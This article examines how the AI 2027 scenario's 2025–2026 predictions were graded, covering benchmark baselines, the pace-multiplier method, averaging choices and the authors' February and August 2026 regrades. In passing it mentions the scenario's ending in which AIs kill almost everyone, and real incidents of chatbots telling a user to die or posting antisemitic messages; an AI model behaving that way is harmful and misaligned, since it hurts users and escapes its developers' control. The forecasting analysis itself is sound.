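# Published scorecards for AI 2027 and similar AI forecasts: who graded them, how, and with what result

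## What AI 2027 predicted for 2025 and 2026

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop from 2025 to the end of the decade. It describes one possible future in detail, not necessarily the one its authors think most likely. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it online on 3 April 2025. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents become good at writing code and speed up the company's own research. By March 2027 they can do all of its coding, and within about a year they have developed into superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one of the two endings the AIs kill almost everybody in 2030, and in the other humans keep control.

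Graders have concentrated on the opening chapters, set in 2025 and 2026, because only those have come due.

*AI 2027* has five authors. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), lead author Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen had founded a group that advises on AI policy, and Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. The team first wrote the period up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and began again. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* web page also credits about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

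### Where the claims are

The main text consists of short sections with dated headings, such as "Mid 2025: Stumbling Agents". On the website, a panel of figures beside the text changes as the reader scrolls. Footnotes hold most of the exact numbers. Five supporting forecasts cover compute, timelines, takeoff, AI goals, and security.

A claim's weight depends partly on which of these it comes from. In AXRP's August 2026 podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that Dean finished most of the compute forecast early and the team used its numbers in the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later. By then, moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so those two forecasts mostly explained the team's reasoning. The compute figures are therefore close to model outputs, but the 2027 date is not.

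Some predictions in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) are more precise in the footnotes than in the main text. The text says that computer-using agents will "struggle to get widespread usage" in mid-2025, which almost any outcome would satisfy. The footnote to that sentence predicts that they will score 65% on a named test.

They use four such tests, or benchmarks:

- OSWorld consists of basic tasks that a person does by operating a computer. OpenAI's agent Operator scored 38% when the authors wrote, and they put a typical skilled non-expert at 70%.
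- SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs that the AI has to fix.
- Cybench consists of hacking exercises.
- RE-Bench consists of AI research engineering tasks with a continuous score instead of a pass mark. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, give the median human score as 0.12 after two hours of work and 0.66 after eight, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had about 0.6.

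In the checkable claims below, a FLOP, the unit of training compute, is a single arithmetic operation, and an H100 is the Nvidia chip that AI 2027 uses as a standard of comparison.

| Period | Claims with a number | Claims in words |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 65% on OSWorld; 85% on SWE-bench Verified; the best agents cost hundreds of dollars a month | Firms advertise agents as "personal assistants", but few people use them; coding agents take instructions over Slack or Teams and sometimes save hours or days; research agents search the web for half an hour; agents are unreliable |
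| Late 2025 | OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on data centres with 2 GW of power and chips equal to 2.5 million H100s; its latest public model, Agent-0, took 10²⁷ FLOP to train; rivals are 3 to 9 months behind | Agent-1, still internal, is very good at helping with AI research, hacks well and could offer substantial help to designers of bioweapons |
| Early 2026 | 80% on OSWorld; 85% on Cybench; 1.3 on RE-Bench; algorithmic progress runs 50% faster with AI help; over 2025, AI company revenues triple, OpenBrain's valuation reaches $1 trillion, annual data-centre spending doubles to $400 billion and the US adds over 5 GW of AI power | OpenBrain releases Agent-1; several rival models, one of them with open weights, match Agent-0; OpenBrain's security can stop only low-priority attacks by capable hackers |
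| Mid-2026 | China holds about 12% of the world's AI compute; its best company, "DeepCent", is about six months behind; almost half of Chinese AI compute and over 80% of new chips go to one collective | China starts to nationalise AI research and builds a development zone at the Tianwan nuclear plant; its intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's model |
| Late 2026 | Agent-1-mini is ten times cheaper than Agent-1; the stock market rises 30% in 2026; 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington; OpenBrain earns $45 billion in the year | The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil; the mainstream stops expecting the hype to blow over; the Department of Defense contracts OpenBrain directly |

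AI 2027 equates the Cybench score with the performance of a top professional team on tasks that take such teams four hours, and the RE-Bench score with that of top experts given eight hours.

Some entries differ between versions of the work. The $45 billion comes from AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, which projects that the leading company's revenue will rise from $4 billion in 2024 to $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027. The panel on the web page now gives $35 billion for 2026, so revenue of $40 billion would beat one figure and miss the other. The defence claim also changed. In the PDF, and in the copy that Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the department "quietly begins" contracting with OpenBrain. On the current web page, it scales up such contracts "quietly but significantly", which implies that they already exist.

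The revenue figure is also easy to misgrade, because it is a total for the calendar year, while AI companies usually report an annualised rate, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If revenue grows smoothly at the forecast's 3.2-fold a year, a total of $45 billion corresponds to an annualised rate of about $76 billion by December. A grader who compares a December rate with the $45 billion will make the forecast look more accurate or more cautious than it was, depending on the case.

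Some of the compute claims are also inconsistent. AI 2027 says OpenBrain's new data centres could train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, "a thousand times more than GPT-4", but it puts GPT-4 at 2×10²⁵, which makes the ratio 500. The thousandfold figure fits Agent-2, which the compute forecast puts at 2×10²⁸ FLOP, with training from April 2026 to March 2027. Agent-1 finishes training in the story's late 2025 section, but the forecast has its training run until February 2026. These slips are small, but because of them a grader could defend marking a claim either late or on time.

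### What kind of claim each one is

Some of AI 2027's predictions are easier than others for people outside AI companies to check. One measurable prediction was that a model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. Graders still have to decide when "mid-2025" ends and whether a score counts if the model gets several attempts at each problem, a question forum readers raised.

OpenBrain is fictional, so grading measurable claims about it also requires choosing a real company for comparison. The compute forecast extrapolates from OpenAI's finances. If Google or Meta took the lead, the forecast's figures would apply only to that company's AI business, treated as a separate company. Choosing whichever company best fits each item, such as one for revenue and another for a benchmark score, makes the scenario look more accurate than using the same company throughout.

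Other claims are descriptive, such as "turmoil" in the job market for junior software engineers. That claim is meaningful, but two fair-minded people could look at the same employment figures and disagree about whether it came true. *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* is a market on Manifold, a play-money prediction site. Its creator promised to avoid questions that nobody could resolve accurately, but the list includes the shift in the "mainstream narrative". Whether a claim like that is judged correct depends almost entirely on the resolution criteria, the written rule for settling a forecasting question.

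Outsiders cannot check some of AI 2027's claims at all. The most important of these is the 50% speed-up in early 2026, which means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. This kind of factor is called uplift. Measuring it requires knowing how fast the company would have moved without its AIs, and even the company doesn't know that for certain.

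Uplift can refer to coding alone or to AI software research as a whole. The scenario's 1.5 refers to research, including the time that experiments take to run. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might yield only 15% faster algorithmic progress, because experiments still have to wait for computing power. So a survey in which engineers report coding 1.5 times as fast would not confirm the claim. The speed-up in overall AI progress would be closer to 1.25, because AI 2027 attributes about half of progress to better algorithms and half to more compute.

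Several of AI 2027's claims were true, or nearly true, when it was published. The clearest example is that agents would cost hundreds of dollars a month, since a footnote cites OpenAI's $200 plan and the coding agent Devin at $500. AI 2027 also used Devin as its model for how coding agents would come to work, and Operator was already a computer-using agent. According to the compute forecast, Agent-0 had been in training since October 2024. Including these claims was reasonable, because a story that starts from the present has to describe it. But a grader who counts the price of agents as a hit, with the same weight as a benchmark score that had not yet been reached, is partly giving credit for describing existing products.

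### A scenario is not a median forecast

AI 2027 takes its title from the arrival of a Superhuman Coder, which falls just after the period that graders can check. A Superhuman Coder is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Under Lifland and Jurkovic's strict definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The authors later adopted a somewhat weaker milestone, the Automated Coder, which arrives when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. A date for one milestone is of little use in judging a forecast of the other unless the grader allows for the difference.

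AI 2027's forecast of the Superhuman Coder relies on the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds, on average, at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled human an hour. The 50% horizon is defined the same way and is longer. In March 2025 the best 80% horizon was 15 minutes, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that it doubled every 4.5 months. At a constant rate, it would double 5.3 times by March 2027 and reach about ten hours. That is well short of the scenario, which has AIs handling tasks that would take a human years by then, so the scenario requires the doublings to speed up. Graders who compare real models with the curve on the website should also check which version they have, because the authors replaced it in December 2025 after finding a mistake.

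A forecaster's median is the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. In April 2025, Lifland's median for the Superhuman Coder was 2030. Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the timelines forecast but is not among the five signatories, had a median of 2028, and the forecasting firm FutureSearch, which co-wrote the timelines forecast, had 2033. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz praised the other forecasters' work and explained why his FutureSearch team expected the milestone later. At launch, Alexander disclosed in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing.

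The forecasters agreed that 2027 was one of the most likely single years. The most likely year can come well before the median when a distribution has a long tail. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. Each year in the later decades was less likely than 2027, but their combined probability was higher.

Alexander described the story to readers as an "80th percentile fast scenario", and a co-author later wrote in a forum reply that it was roughly his own 80th percentile for aggressiveness. On that reading, the authors saw about a one in five chance of events moving this fast or faster. The website's front page had no such caveat until 22 November 2025, when the authors added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and their medians were "somewhat longer". They have since changed those medians more than once. Many readers would have seen only the title and an introduction that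 called the scenario "our best guess", so it is understandable that they took it as a straightforward prediction.

Whether the scenario was wrong and whether the forecasters were wrong are separate questions. If 2027 ends without a Superhuman Coder, the scenario will have failed on its central event, but that will count only slightly against Lifland, who gave about even odds that the milestone would come after 2030. Evidence that he was a poor forecaster would have to show that his probabilities were bad, for instance because outcomes kept falling outside his ranges. Conversely, a Superhuman Coder in March 2027 would match the scenario but count against FutureSearch's forecast, whose 80% interval began only that year.

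This defence is weaker for the claims about 2025 and 2026. AI 2027 introduces its benchmark scores with "we forecast" and "we predict", and the web page describes everything up to the end of 2026 as "substantially more grounded" than the rest, because it mostly extends straight lines. However, the scores have no ranges, and Alexander's label covered the whole scenario, so it is unclear whether 85% on SWE-bench Verified was the score the team expected or the score a fast scenario would require. The first reading is more natural, so a miss on that score should count against the team as forecasters, while the absence of a protest in Washington should not. Lifland drew a similar line in the AXRP interview, saying that the team tried to get the high-level course of events right and filled in specifics it knew to be individually unlikely.

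The gradings began within months of publication. The last entry below is the closing date of a market that people can still trade.

| Date | Grader | What they graded |
|---|---|---|
| Mid to late 2025 | Readers on the forum LessWrong | The mid-2025 section, mainly agents and coding |
| October 2025 | FutureSearch (2025) | The path to the Superhuman Coder, six months after publication |
| February 2026 | AI 2027's own authors | The predictions for 2025 |
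| August 2026 | AI 2027's own authors | The near-term predictions, for a second time |
| 31 December 2026 | Traders on Manifold | Selected claims up to late 2026, among them revenue, training compute and Chinese nationalisation |

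## How the authors reached "65% of the predicted pace" in February 2026

On 12 February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI 2027 authors' first grading of their own scenario. They found that the quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65% of the pace the scenario depicted, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

They use grading as a forecasting method. A forecaster writes a detailed trajectory, waits, and checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecaster estimates how much faster or slower events are moving and stretches or compresses the rest of the trajectory to match. The 65% is therefore the pace of events relative to the forecast, not the share of predictions that came true.

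A delay also lowers the pace more when the predicted date is soon after publication. A milestone that arrives a month late has a pace of 0.5x if the scenario put it one month after publication, but about 0.95x if the scenario put it 20 months after. Everything that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded in February was due within nine months of publication, so a slip of a few weeks could lower the pace a lot.

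### From a prediction to a pace

The authors graded 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about compute. Their takeaways also cover SWE-bench Verified, time horizons, revenue and valuation, and AI's uplift to software research. One author told a reader on the AI Futures Project blog that the cut-off date was exactly the end of 2025. This excluded Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released shortly before the post, but he doubted that they would have changed the result much.

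Each prediction got a pace multiplier: 1x if reality kept up with AI 2027, 2x if it moved twice as fast, 0.5x if it moved half as fast. In the post the authors define the multiplier only in those words, and they keep the calculations in a linked spreadsheet. The figures they give in prose still allow a reconstruction. The simplest formula that fits them is:

pace = (months the scenario takes to reach a level) ÷ (months reality takes to reach it)

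Both counts start in April 2025. This is an inference from the published results, and the spreadsheet may differ from it in detail.

OpenAI's valuation most clearly shows how a grade depends on the date assigned to a milestone. The valuation was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and $500 billion in October, but the scenario had it reaching $500 billion in June. The predicted rise took two months and the actual rise took six, which gives 0.33x. Lifland later put the grade at 44%, which fits a milestone date of about 22 June. From 3 April to 22 June is about 2.6 months, and 2.6 divided by 6 is about 0.44. AI 2027 does not specify the week, but moving the milestone from the start of June to the end would raise the grade from about 0.33x to just under 0.5x.

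The authors also chose to measure elapsed time only up to October, when OpenAI reached that valuation. If they had measured to their own cut-off of 31 December and kept the October valuation, the pace would have been 0.29x. Stopping in October seems more reasonable, since outsiders learn a private company's value only when someone buys its shares.

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The authors give $55 billion as the scenario's figure for the end of 2026, so predicted revenue roughly triples in a year, and the extra $2 billion equals a little over a month of predicted growth. Revenue therefore made about 10.1 months of predicted progress in 9 months, a pace of 1.13x. Lifland has said that the valuation and revenue grades averaged 80%, which implies about 1.16x for revenue. The two estimates are close, given how much the published figures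 are rounded.

The revenue grade depends on which of the scenario's revenue figures the grader uses. In the compute forecast, revenue for calendar year 2025 totals $14 billion, which implies an annualised rate of about $24 billion by December if revenue grows smoothly at the forecast's own rate. By that measure, OpenAI's $20 billion would be about two months behind, and the pace would fall to roughly 0.8x.

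### The SWE-bench grade

The authors called progress on SWE-bench Verified surprisingly slow. They had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. The score rose 2.5 points instead of 13, or 19% of the predicted gain. If the predicted rise was linear, progress also ran at 19% of the predicted pace, because the scenario would have reached 74.5% in 19% of the time.

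A grader could object that the authors scored this question as of mid-2025 and ignored later results. Forecasters in a separate survey had expected 88% by the end of the year, and the actual figure was 81%, which covers 9 of the 13 points the scenario predicted. If the scenario's gain follows a straight line ending in late June, those 9 points take about two months. They actually took up to nine months, so the pace is about 0.23x. If "mid-2025" runs to the end of August, the pace is about 0.38x, which is still poor.

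The starting score matters more. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, a forum review from mid-2025, gives the best score as around 65%, not 72%, when AI 2027 came out, and 75% at the time of the review. Another forum reader distinguished between results from a single attempt at each problem and results where the AI makes several attempts in parallel and a scoring function picks the best. With several attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had 70.3% when AI 2027 came out, and Claude Sonnet 4 later reached 80.2%.

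| Starting score | Mid-2025 score | Share of the gain to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 72%, the authors' baseline | 74.5% | 0.19 |
| 65%, the forum review's baseline | 75% | 0.50 |
| 70.3%, several attempts | 80.2%, several attempts | 0.67 |

The benchmark fell short of the prediction in all three rows. In one it barely improved, and in another it improved at about two-thirds of the predicted pace, close to the headline figure. Because the window is short and the predicted gain is small, a difference of a few points at either end changes the calculated pace several-fold. AI 2027 did not state its baseline next to the prediction, and doing so would have resolved most of this ambiguity.

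### Two grades for the time horizon

The time-horizon grade depends on which curve represents AI 2027. The same METR measurements show the 80% time horizon growing at 1.04x the pace of one curve and 0.66x the pace of another. The authors adjusted for METR's updated task suite, Time Horizon 1.1.

The 0.66x comes from the graph that AI 2027 displayed when it launched. The authors meant to draw a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 15% less time than the one before. For example, with the timelines forecast's 15-minute starting point and 4.5-month initial doubling time, the doublings would take 4.5 months, 3.8 months, 3.3 months and so on. About ten of them would fit between March 2025 and March 2027, bringing the horizon to some 240 hours, or six working weeks. With a constant doubling time, it would reach only ten hours. Because the shrinking doubling times add up to 4.5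 ÷ 0.15 = 30 months, the horizon would become infinite in September 2027.

The code instead applied the 15% speed-up to each doubling of the *logarithm* of the time horizon. Doubling a number's logarithm squares the number, so a 15-minute horizon would grow to 225 minutes in one step and to more than 50,000 minutes in the next. The results would be different if the horizon were measured in hours or seconds, so the rule has no clear meaning as a claim about AI.

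In June 2025, before anyone had noticed this, a forum writer called titotal raised a different problem with the same graph. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal complained that the curve looked like an output of the authors' timelines model but wasn't one. The authors agreed. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), they explained that the curve was a simplified stand-in, and that they had chosen the 15% so that a Superhuman Coder would arrive at about the right time. Lifland had planned to replace it with a real model run but ran out of time before the launch. In the same response, they reported the coding error and apologised for it.

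The response compares three curves:

- The original curve, with the error, lies at the fringes of the model's own range. It has the time horizon growing very fast in 2025.
- The intended curve, with the 15% rule coded correctly, still grows faster in 2025 than a typical model run, but it falls fairly well within the range.
- The central trajectory is a typical run among those in which the model produces a Superhuman Coder in March 2027. This is the one that gives 1.04x.

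The original curve and the central trajectory reach a similar place by the start of 2027, but they differ most in 2025, the year being graded, so the result depends on which one is used. The better grade for the April 2025 model is 1.04x, while 0.66x is the better grade for what readers saw for most of 2025. Readers who judged new models against the published graph were using the wrong curve through no fault of their own. The authors add that if they had used their newer model in April 2025, the grade would have fallen somewhere between the two.

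They also point out that the error weakened their own case. New models landed on the original curve in spring 2025, and Kokotajlo and Alexander cited this as support. The same models would have been above the central trajectory, which would have looked like stronger evidence for short timelines. That seems right, but the authors concede in the response that the data points were mostly evidence about how fast the horizon was doubling, and much less about whether the doublings were speeding up, as the scenario requires. A pace of 1.04x on the early, flatter part of a curve is compatible with a plain exponential, in which the doublings never speed up.

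The ambiguity is greater for 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo say that a central trajectory from the April 2025 model reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. In their newer model, a trajectory they fitted by hand to run at AI 2027's speed reaches about a year. Both are supposed to represent the same scenario, but they differ by a factor of about 17. One reader asked in the comments which of them was the prediction. The answer matters because a real horizon of two months at the end of 2026 would be ahead of the first curve and well behind the second.

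### From 15 grades to one number

When the authors average over categories, such as compute or revenue and valuation, they get between 58% and 66%, depending on whether they use means or medians. When they average over the 15 individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. Their headline figure of "roughly 65%" comes from the top of the category range.

The median grade was 84% of the depicted pace, so at least eight of the 15 predictions were coming true at that pace or faster. A group of slower ones pulled the average down.

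The authors prefer categories because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which they consider less central to the pace of AI progress. Most of their uncertainty is about what capabilities a given amount of compute will produce, and they can observe capabilities directly.

The gap between 75% and 65% can come almost entirely from giving compute less weight. The 15 grades have a mean of 0.75x, and seven of them are for compute, where the authors describe growth as mostly on pace. If those seven averaged exactly 1x, the other eight averaged only 0.53x. If compute averaged 0.9x, the others averaged 0.62x. If the five subjects in the takeaways are the five categories and each has equal weight, compute's weight falls from seven-fifteenths to one-fifth. With compute at 1x and the rest at 0.53x, the overall average then falls from 0.75x to about 0.63x, which is inside the published range.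 A fuller description of the result would be that compute was near schedule while everything else ran at somewhat over half the predicted pace.

A better argument for categories than the one the authors give is that several of the compute claims overlap. AI 2027's figures for OpenBrain's data-centre spending, electrical power and chips at the end of 2025 describe a single build-out, so if it is on schedule, all three will tend to score well. Scoring them separately would count one success several times.

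The argument against averaging by category is that it gives a lot of weight to a single uncertain grade. If SWE-bench Verified is alone in its category, changing its grade from 0.19x to 0.50x, which only requires using the lower baseline, moves a five-category average by about 6 points and a 15-item average by about 2. If the time-horizon grade is also alone in its category, changing it from 1.04x to 0.66x moves the five-category average by almost 8 points. That is about as wide as the whole range of 58% to 66%, which reflects different ways of averaging the grades but not the uncertainty in the grades themselves.

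Some of the grades were very uncertain. Outsiders have no reliable figures for training compute. The authors' best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they described their uncertainty as extremely wide. They graded uplift as behind pace mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, and critics have argued over how to interpret that grade.

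On balance, the category method is defensible, and it lowered the authors' score. It would be more convincing if they had chosen it before seeing the results, but they don't say they did, and AI 2027 did not specify how to average the grades.

Another problem is that the authors work out dates from an average of speeds, which gives an earlier date than averaging the times taken. For example, revenue at 1.16x and valuation at 0.44x average to 0.80x, which suggests that things take 25% longer than in the scenario. But revenue took 0.86 times as long as the scenario allowed and valuation took 2.27 times as long, which averages to 1.57, or 57% longer. Which average is right depends on how revenue, valuation and the other measures relate to the arrival of powerful AI, and nobody knows that.

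### From a pace to a date

The extrapolation assumes that the pace stays constant from April 2025 onwards. At 65% of the predicted pace, the nine months to the end of 2025 produced 5.9 months of the scenario's progress, the level AI 2027 had forecast for late September.

To adjust the date of a later event, one divides the number of months between April 2025 and its date in the scenario by the pace. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the Superhuman Coder in March 2027 (month 23) and artificial superintelligence in December 2027 (month 32). At 65% of the predicted pace, these move to March 2028 (month 35) and May 2029 (month 49).

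The second date matches the "mid-2029" that Lifland and Kokotajlo give for the end of the takeoff, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence. The first doesn't match their start date of late 2027. They probably placed full coding automation around January 2027 in the scenario (month 21), since 21 ÷ 0.65 is about 32 months, which gives December 2027. They describe the scenario's takeoff as happening "over the course of 2027", and by February 2026 they were using the Automated Coder milestone, which is weaker than Superhuman Coder and would come somewhat earlier. Applying the 65% to the Superhuman Coder milestone gives spring 2028.

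The choice of average makes a large difference to the dates:

| Pace | Full coding automation, if January 2027 in the scenario | Superhuman Coder, March 2027 in the scenario | Superintelligence, December 2027 in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58%, lowest category average | April 2028 | July 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65%, headline | December 2027 | March 2028 | May 2029 |
| 75%, mean of 15 predictions | August 2027 | October 2027 | October 2028 |
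| 84%, median of 15 predictions | May 2027 | July 2027 | June 2028 |

These averages all come from the same 15 grades, but the lowest and highest give dates a year apart for the Superhuman Coder and almost a year and a half apart for superintelligence.

The authors then adjusted for a slowdown they expect in the growth of training compute and the number of human researchers. This would slow progress, even before counting any help from AI itself. They estimated the effect with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), their newer simulation of timelines and takeoff. They first set its parameters so that, without the slowdown, takeoff happened at the dates the 65% pace implies. With the slowdown added, the dates ranged from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

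The adjustment moves the start of the takeoff later by about half a year and the end by about a year, which they call "slightly later". The takeoff lasts about one year in the scenario, a year and a half after the division by 0.65, and two years after the adjustment. The simulation leaves out AI that automates hardware research, which would shorten the takeoff.

Neither author adopted these dates as his own forecast. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, with a takeoff of about one year. Lifland's was in the early 2030s, with a takeoff of about two years. Both medians are later than the extrapolated mid-2028. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the extrapolation as one method to use alongside others, and they seem to have given it limited weight.

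That caution is sensible, because the constant pace is a strong assumption. After 2026 the scenario stops simply extending trends, and progress speeds up once AIs are doing the research. Nine months of data on benchmarks, revenue and data centres can show whether the trends are running late, but they are weak evidence of whether the speed-up will happen at all. A slow 2025 could be followed by explosive progress in 2028 or by a year much like 2026. The authors expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) revised the pace to roughly 70–90%, so the February dates are no longer the authors' latest.

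### The predictions without numbers

For the rest of the text, Lifland and Kokotajlo quoted AI 2027 passage by passage, skipping the sentences they had already graded with a number, and commented on each passage in a sentence or two. None of their nine comments includes a multiplier.

The section on mid-2025 did well. AI 2027 described computer-using agents that were advertised as personal assistants but that few people used. The authors point to OpenAI's ChatGPT agent of July 2025, whose launch post showed it booking a trip on Expedia. For coding agents, they cite Claude Code, which by September 2025 had annualized revenue of over $500 million, with usage up more than tenfold in three months. AI 2027 had also described people using such agents through Slack or Teams, and the authors concede that few did. They judge the passage on unreliable agents broadly accurate, and think coding agents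 might have been slightly more reliable than they had expected.

The results for late 2025 were more mixed. AI 2027 had predicted that OpenBrain's rivals would be three to nine months behind, but the authors now saw a lead of zero to two months among the top American companies. This is a clear miss, and it matters because much of the plot depends on one company being ahead. AIs were helping a lot with coding and less with the rest of AI research, which the authors considered compatible with a model that is "great at helping with AI research". They thought AIs were very strong at hacking when assisting humans, but were unsure how good AIs were at it on their own.

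The authors acknowledge that one success was easy because what they described was already true when they published. AI 2027 explains over several paragraphs how companies train a model to follow a written specification and how hard it is to verify that the training worked.

The other possible miss is AI 2027's prediction that deployed models would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for its erratic behaviour. In July 2025, three months after publication, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". The authors list this as a potential counterexample but leave it undecided, because a footnote had limited the prediction to behaviour that users did not prompt, and only some of Grok's was unprompted. A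 stricter grader would have marked the prediction wrong, because readers of the passage would expect such incidents to stop, and this was one of the best-known.

Readers raised several objections in the comments on the AI Futures Project blog. One asked which company the authors thought was zero to two months ahead, since different companies now lead in different areas. Without a named leader, it is hard to tell what they were grading. The same reader had taken the claim that models are "frequently updated" after training to mean daily or weekly retraining, and gave it a B or B- because the authors never said how often the updates happened. An author replied that retraining of that kind only happens in early 2027 in the story. He is right about the story, but "frequently" is open to different readings.

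The reader also noticed that the list of qualitative grades left out a nontrivial difference between the scenario and reality. AI 2027 gives the impression that OpenBrain uses Agent-1 internally for months before the public sees it, but by early 2026 the gap between internal and public models seemed closer to one month. The author agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it.

Another reader asked how the authors could count the passages about Agent-1 as mostly correct. On the April 2025 graph, Agent-1 seems to need an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month of work, which suggested to the reader that no company had built anything like it. The objection is weaker because that graph had the coding error. But it does reveal a weakness in the method, because the authors graded Agent-1's description against whatever models existed at the end of 2025 without first asking whether any of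 them was Agent-1.

The most detailed objection was about biological weapons. AI 2027 said that Agent-1 could offer substantial help to terrorists designing them. The authors called this on track because OpenAI had raised its biological capability level to "High" and Anthropic had moved to ASL-3, a stricter tier of safeguards. The reader replied that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and that OpenAI had said it expected upcoming models to reach the High level. Both decisions were precautions taken under uncertainty. The reader added that the underlying studies mostly tested novices, with much less evidence of AI helping people with laboratory work or helping experts past the hardest steps. I think "on track" is too generous, because the companies' decisions are evidence that they took the risk seriously but don't show that a model could provide the help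 AI 2027 describes.

The qualitative grades can be reconciled with the 65% figure. Progress at 65% of the predicted pace would be about three months behind after nine months. The statement that agents are impressive but unreliable would be as true in late September as in late December, so grading most of these passages could not have revealed a lag of that size.

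## What the authors changed when they regraded in August 2026

On August 16, 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead estimated that AI progress had moved closer to the pace in their scenario. They put it at roughly 70–90% of AI 2027's pace, depending on which metrics they included and how they averaged them, and used 75% when they needed a single figure. The new grade is a short part of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which is mostly about new ways to forecast the Automated Coder.

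The rise from 65% to 75% understates how much progress sped up in 2026, because each grade covers the whole period since April 2025, including the slow start. The 65% grade from February meant 5.9 months of scenario progress by the end of 2025, and the 75% grade meant about 12.4 months by mid-August 2026. Progress in 2026 was therefore 6.5 scenario months in seven and a half months, or about 87% of the scenario's pace. Even 70%, the bottom of the range, implies about 76% for 2026.

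This calculation assumes that both grades measure the same thing, and they don't, because the authors also changed the list of predictions.

### What they took out

The authors dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmark scores and late-2025 compute. Removing the benchmarks should raise the overall score, since SWE-bench Verified was graded at only 0.19x in February, but removing compute should lower it, since compute was mostly on pace.

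The net effect depends on the method of averaging. The table below shows the February grade recalculated with predictions removed and no new evidence added. As before, the calculation assumes five equally weighted categories, with SWE-bench Verified alone in one of them. The ranges in the last row come from grading compute at either 1x or 0.9x.

| | Average of five categories | Average of 15 predictions |
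|---|---|---|
| February grade | 65% | 75% |
| Without SWE-bench Verified | 77% | 79% |
| Without SWE-bench Verified or compute | 69–72% | 58–68% |

The authors prefer to average by category. Under that method, the removals alone would account for four to seven points of the ten-point rise from 65% to 75%. Under the other method, the removals would have lowered the score, so new evidence would have to have raised it by more than ten points.

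The comparison is also uneven because the February range of 58–66% covered only category averages. If the August range also covers averages over individual predictions, the comparable February range is 58–84%, and the improvement is 12 points at the low end and six at the high end.

Dropping old predictions from a measure of current pace makes sense, because a score due in mid-2025 is little help in judging 2026 and would permanently lower the average. But it also removes AI 2027's worst benchmark miss from the total, so the August figure is a poor guide to how well the scenario predicted its first year. Judging the authors' forecasting skill requires the February grades as well.

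The authors had too little data to grade one prediction, which was about the compute budget of DeepCent, the scenario's leading Chinese company. Leaving it out probably helped the score slightly. In AI 2027, DeepCent has a large budget partly because the Chinese state concentrates chips in one place, and the authors think this hasn't happened.

They also began to estimate uplift separately for public models and for models that companies use only internally. In February they had compared a single estimate with both of the scenario's figures. If that estimate described public models, the separate internal figure would be higher and would raise the grade. If it described the best internal models, the separate public figure would be lower and would reduce the grade.

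### Why uplift scored so badly

Uplift progressed at a much lower relative pace than the other metrics, and the AI Futures Project authors again attribute part of the gap to their overestimate for early 2025. One of them explained on the project's blog that METR's study showing AI slowing developers down had not come out when they wrote the scenario. Their estimate for late 2025 was about what they had originally estimated for early 2025.

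The pace method works badly for uplift. If today's uplift equals the level the scenario assumed on its first day, the pace is zero no matter how fast uplift is growing, because the scenario took no time to reach that level. The authors concede that "pace" is a less natural description for this metric than for the others. Uplift was behind the scenario, but mostly by a fixed amount, so a forecaster who reads the low grade as slow growth will predict the later milestones too late.

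### One valuation, several grades

The valuation grade can change a lot depending on when it is made. In February, it was 0.44x, based on OpenAI's $500 billion valuation. In May, Lifland wrote in a discussion under a newsletter's review of the scenario that valuation was now about on trend, close to the $1 trillion that AI 2027 depicts for April 2026.

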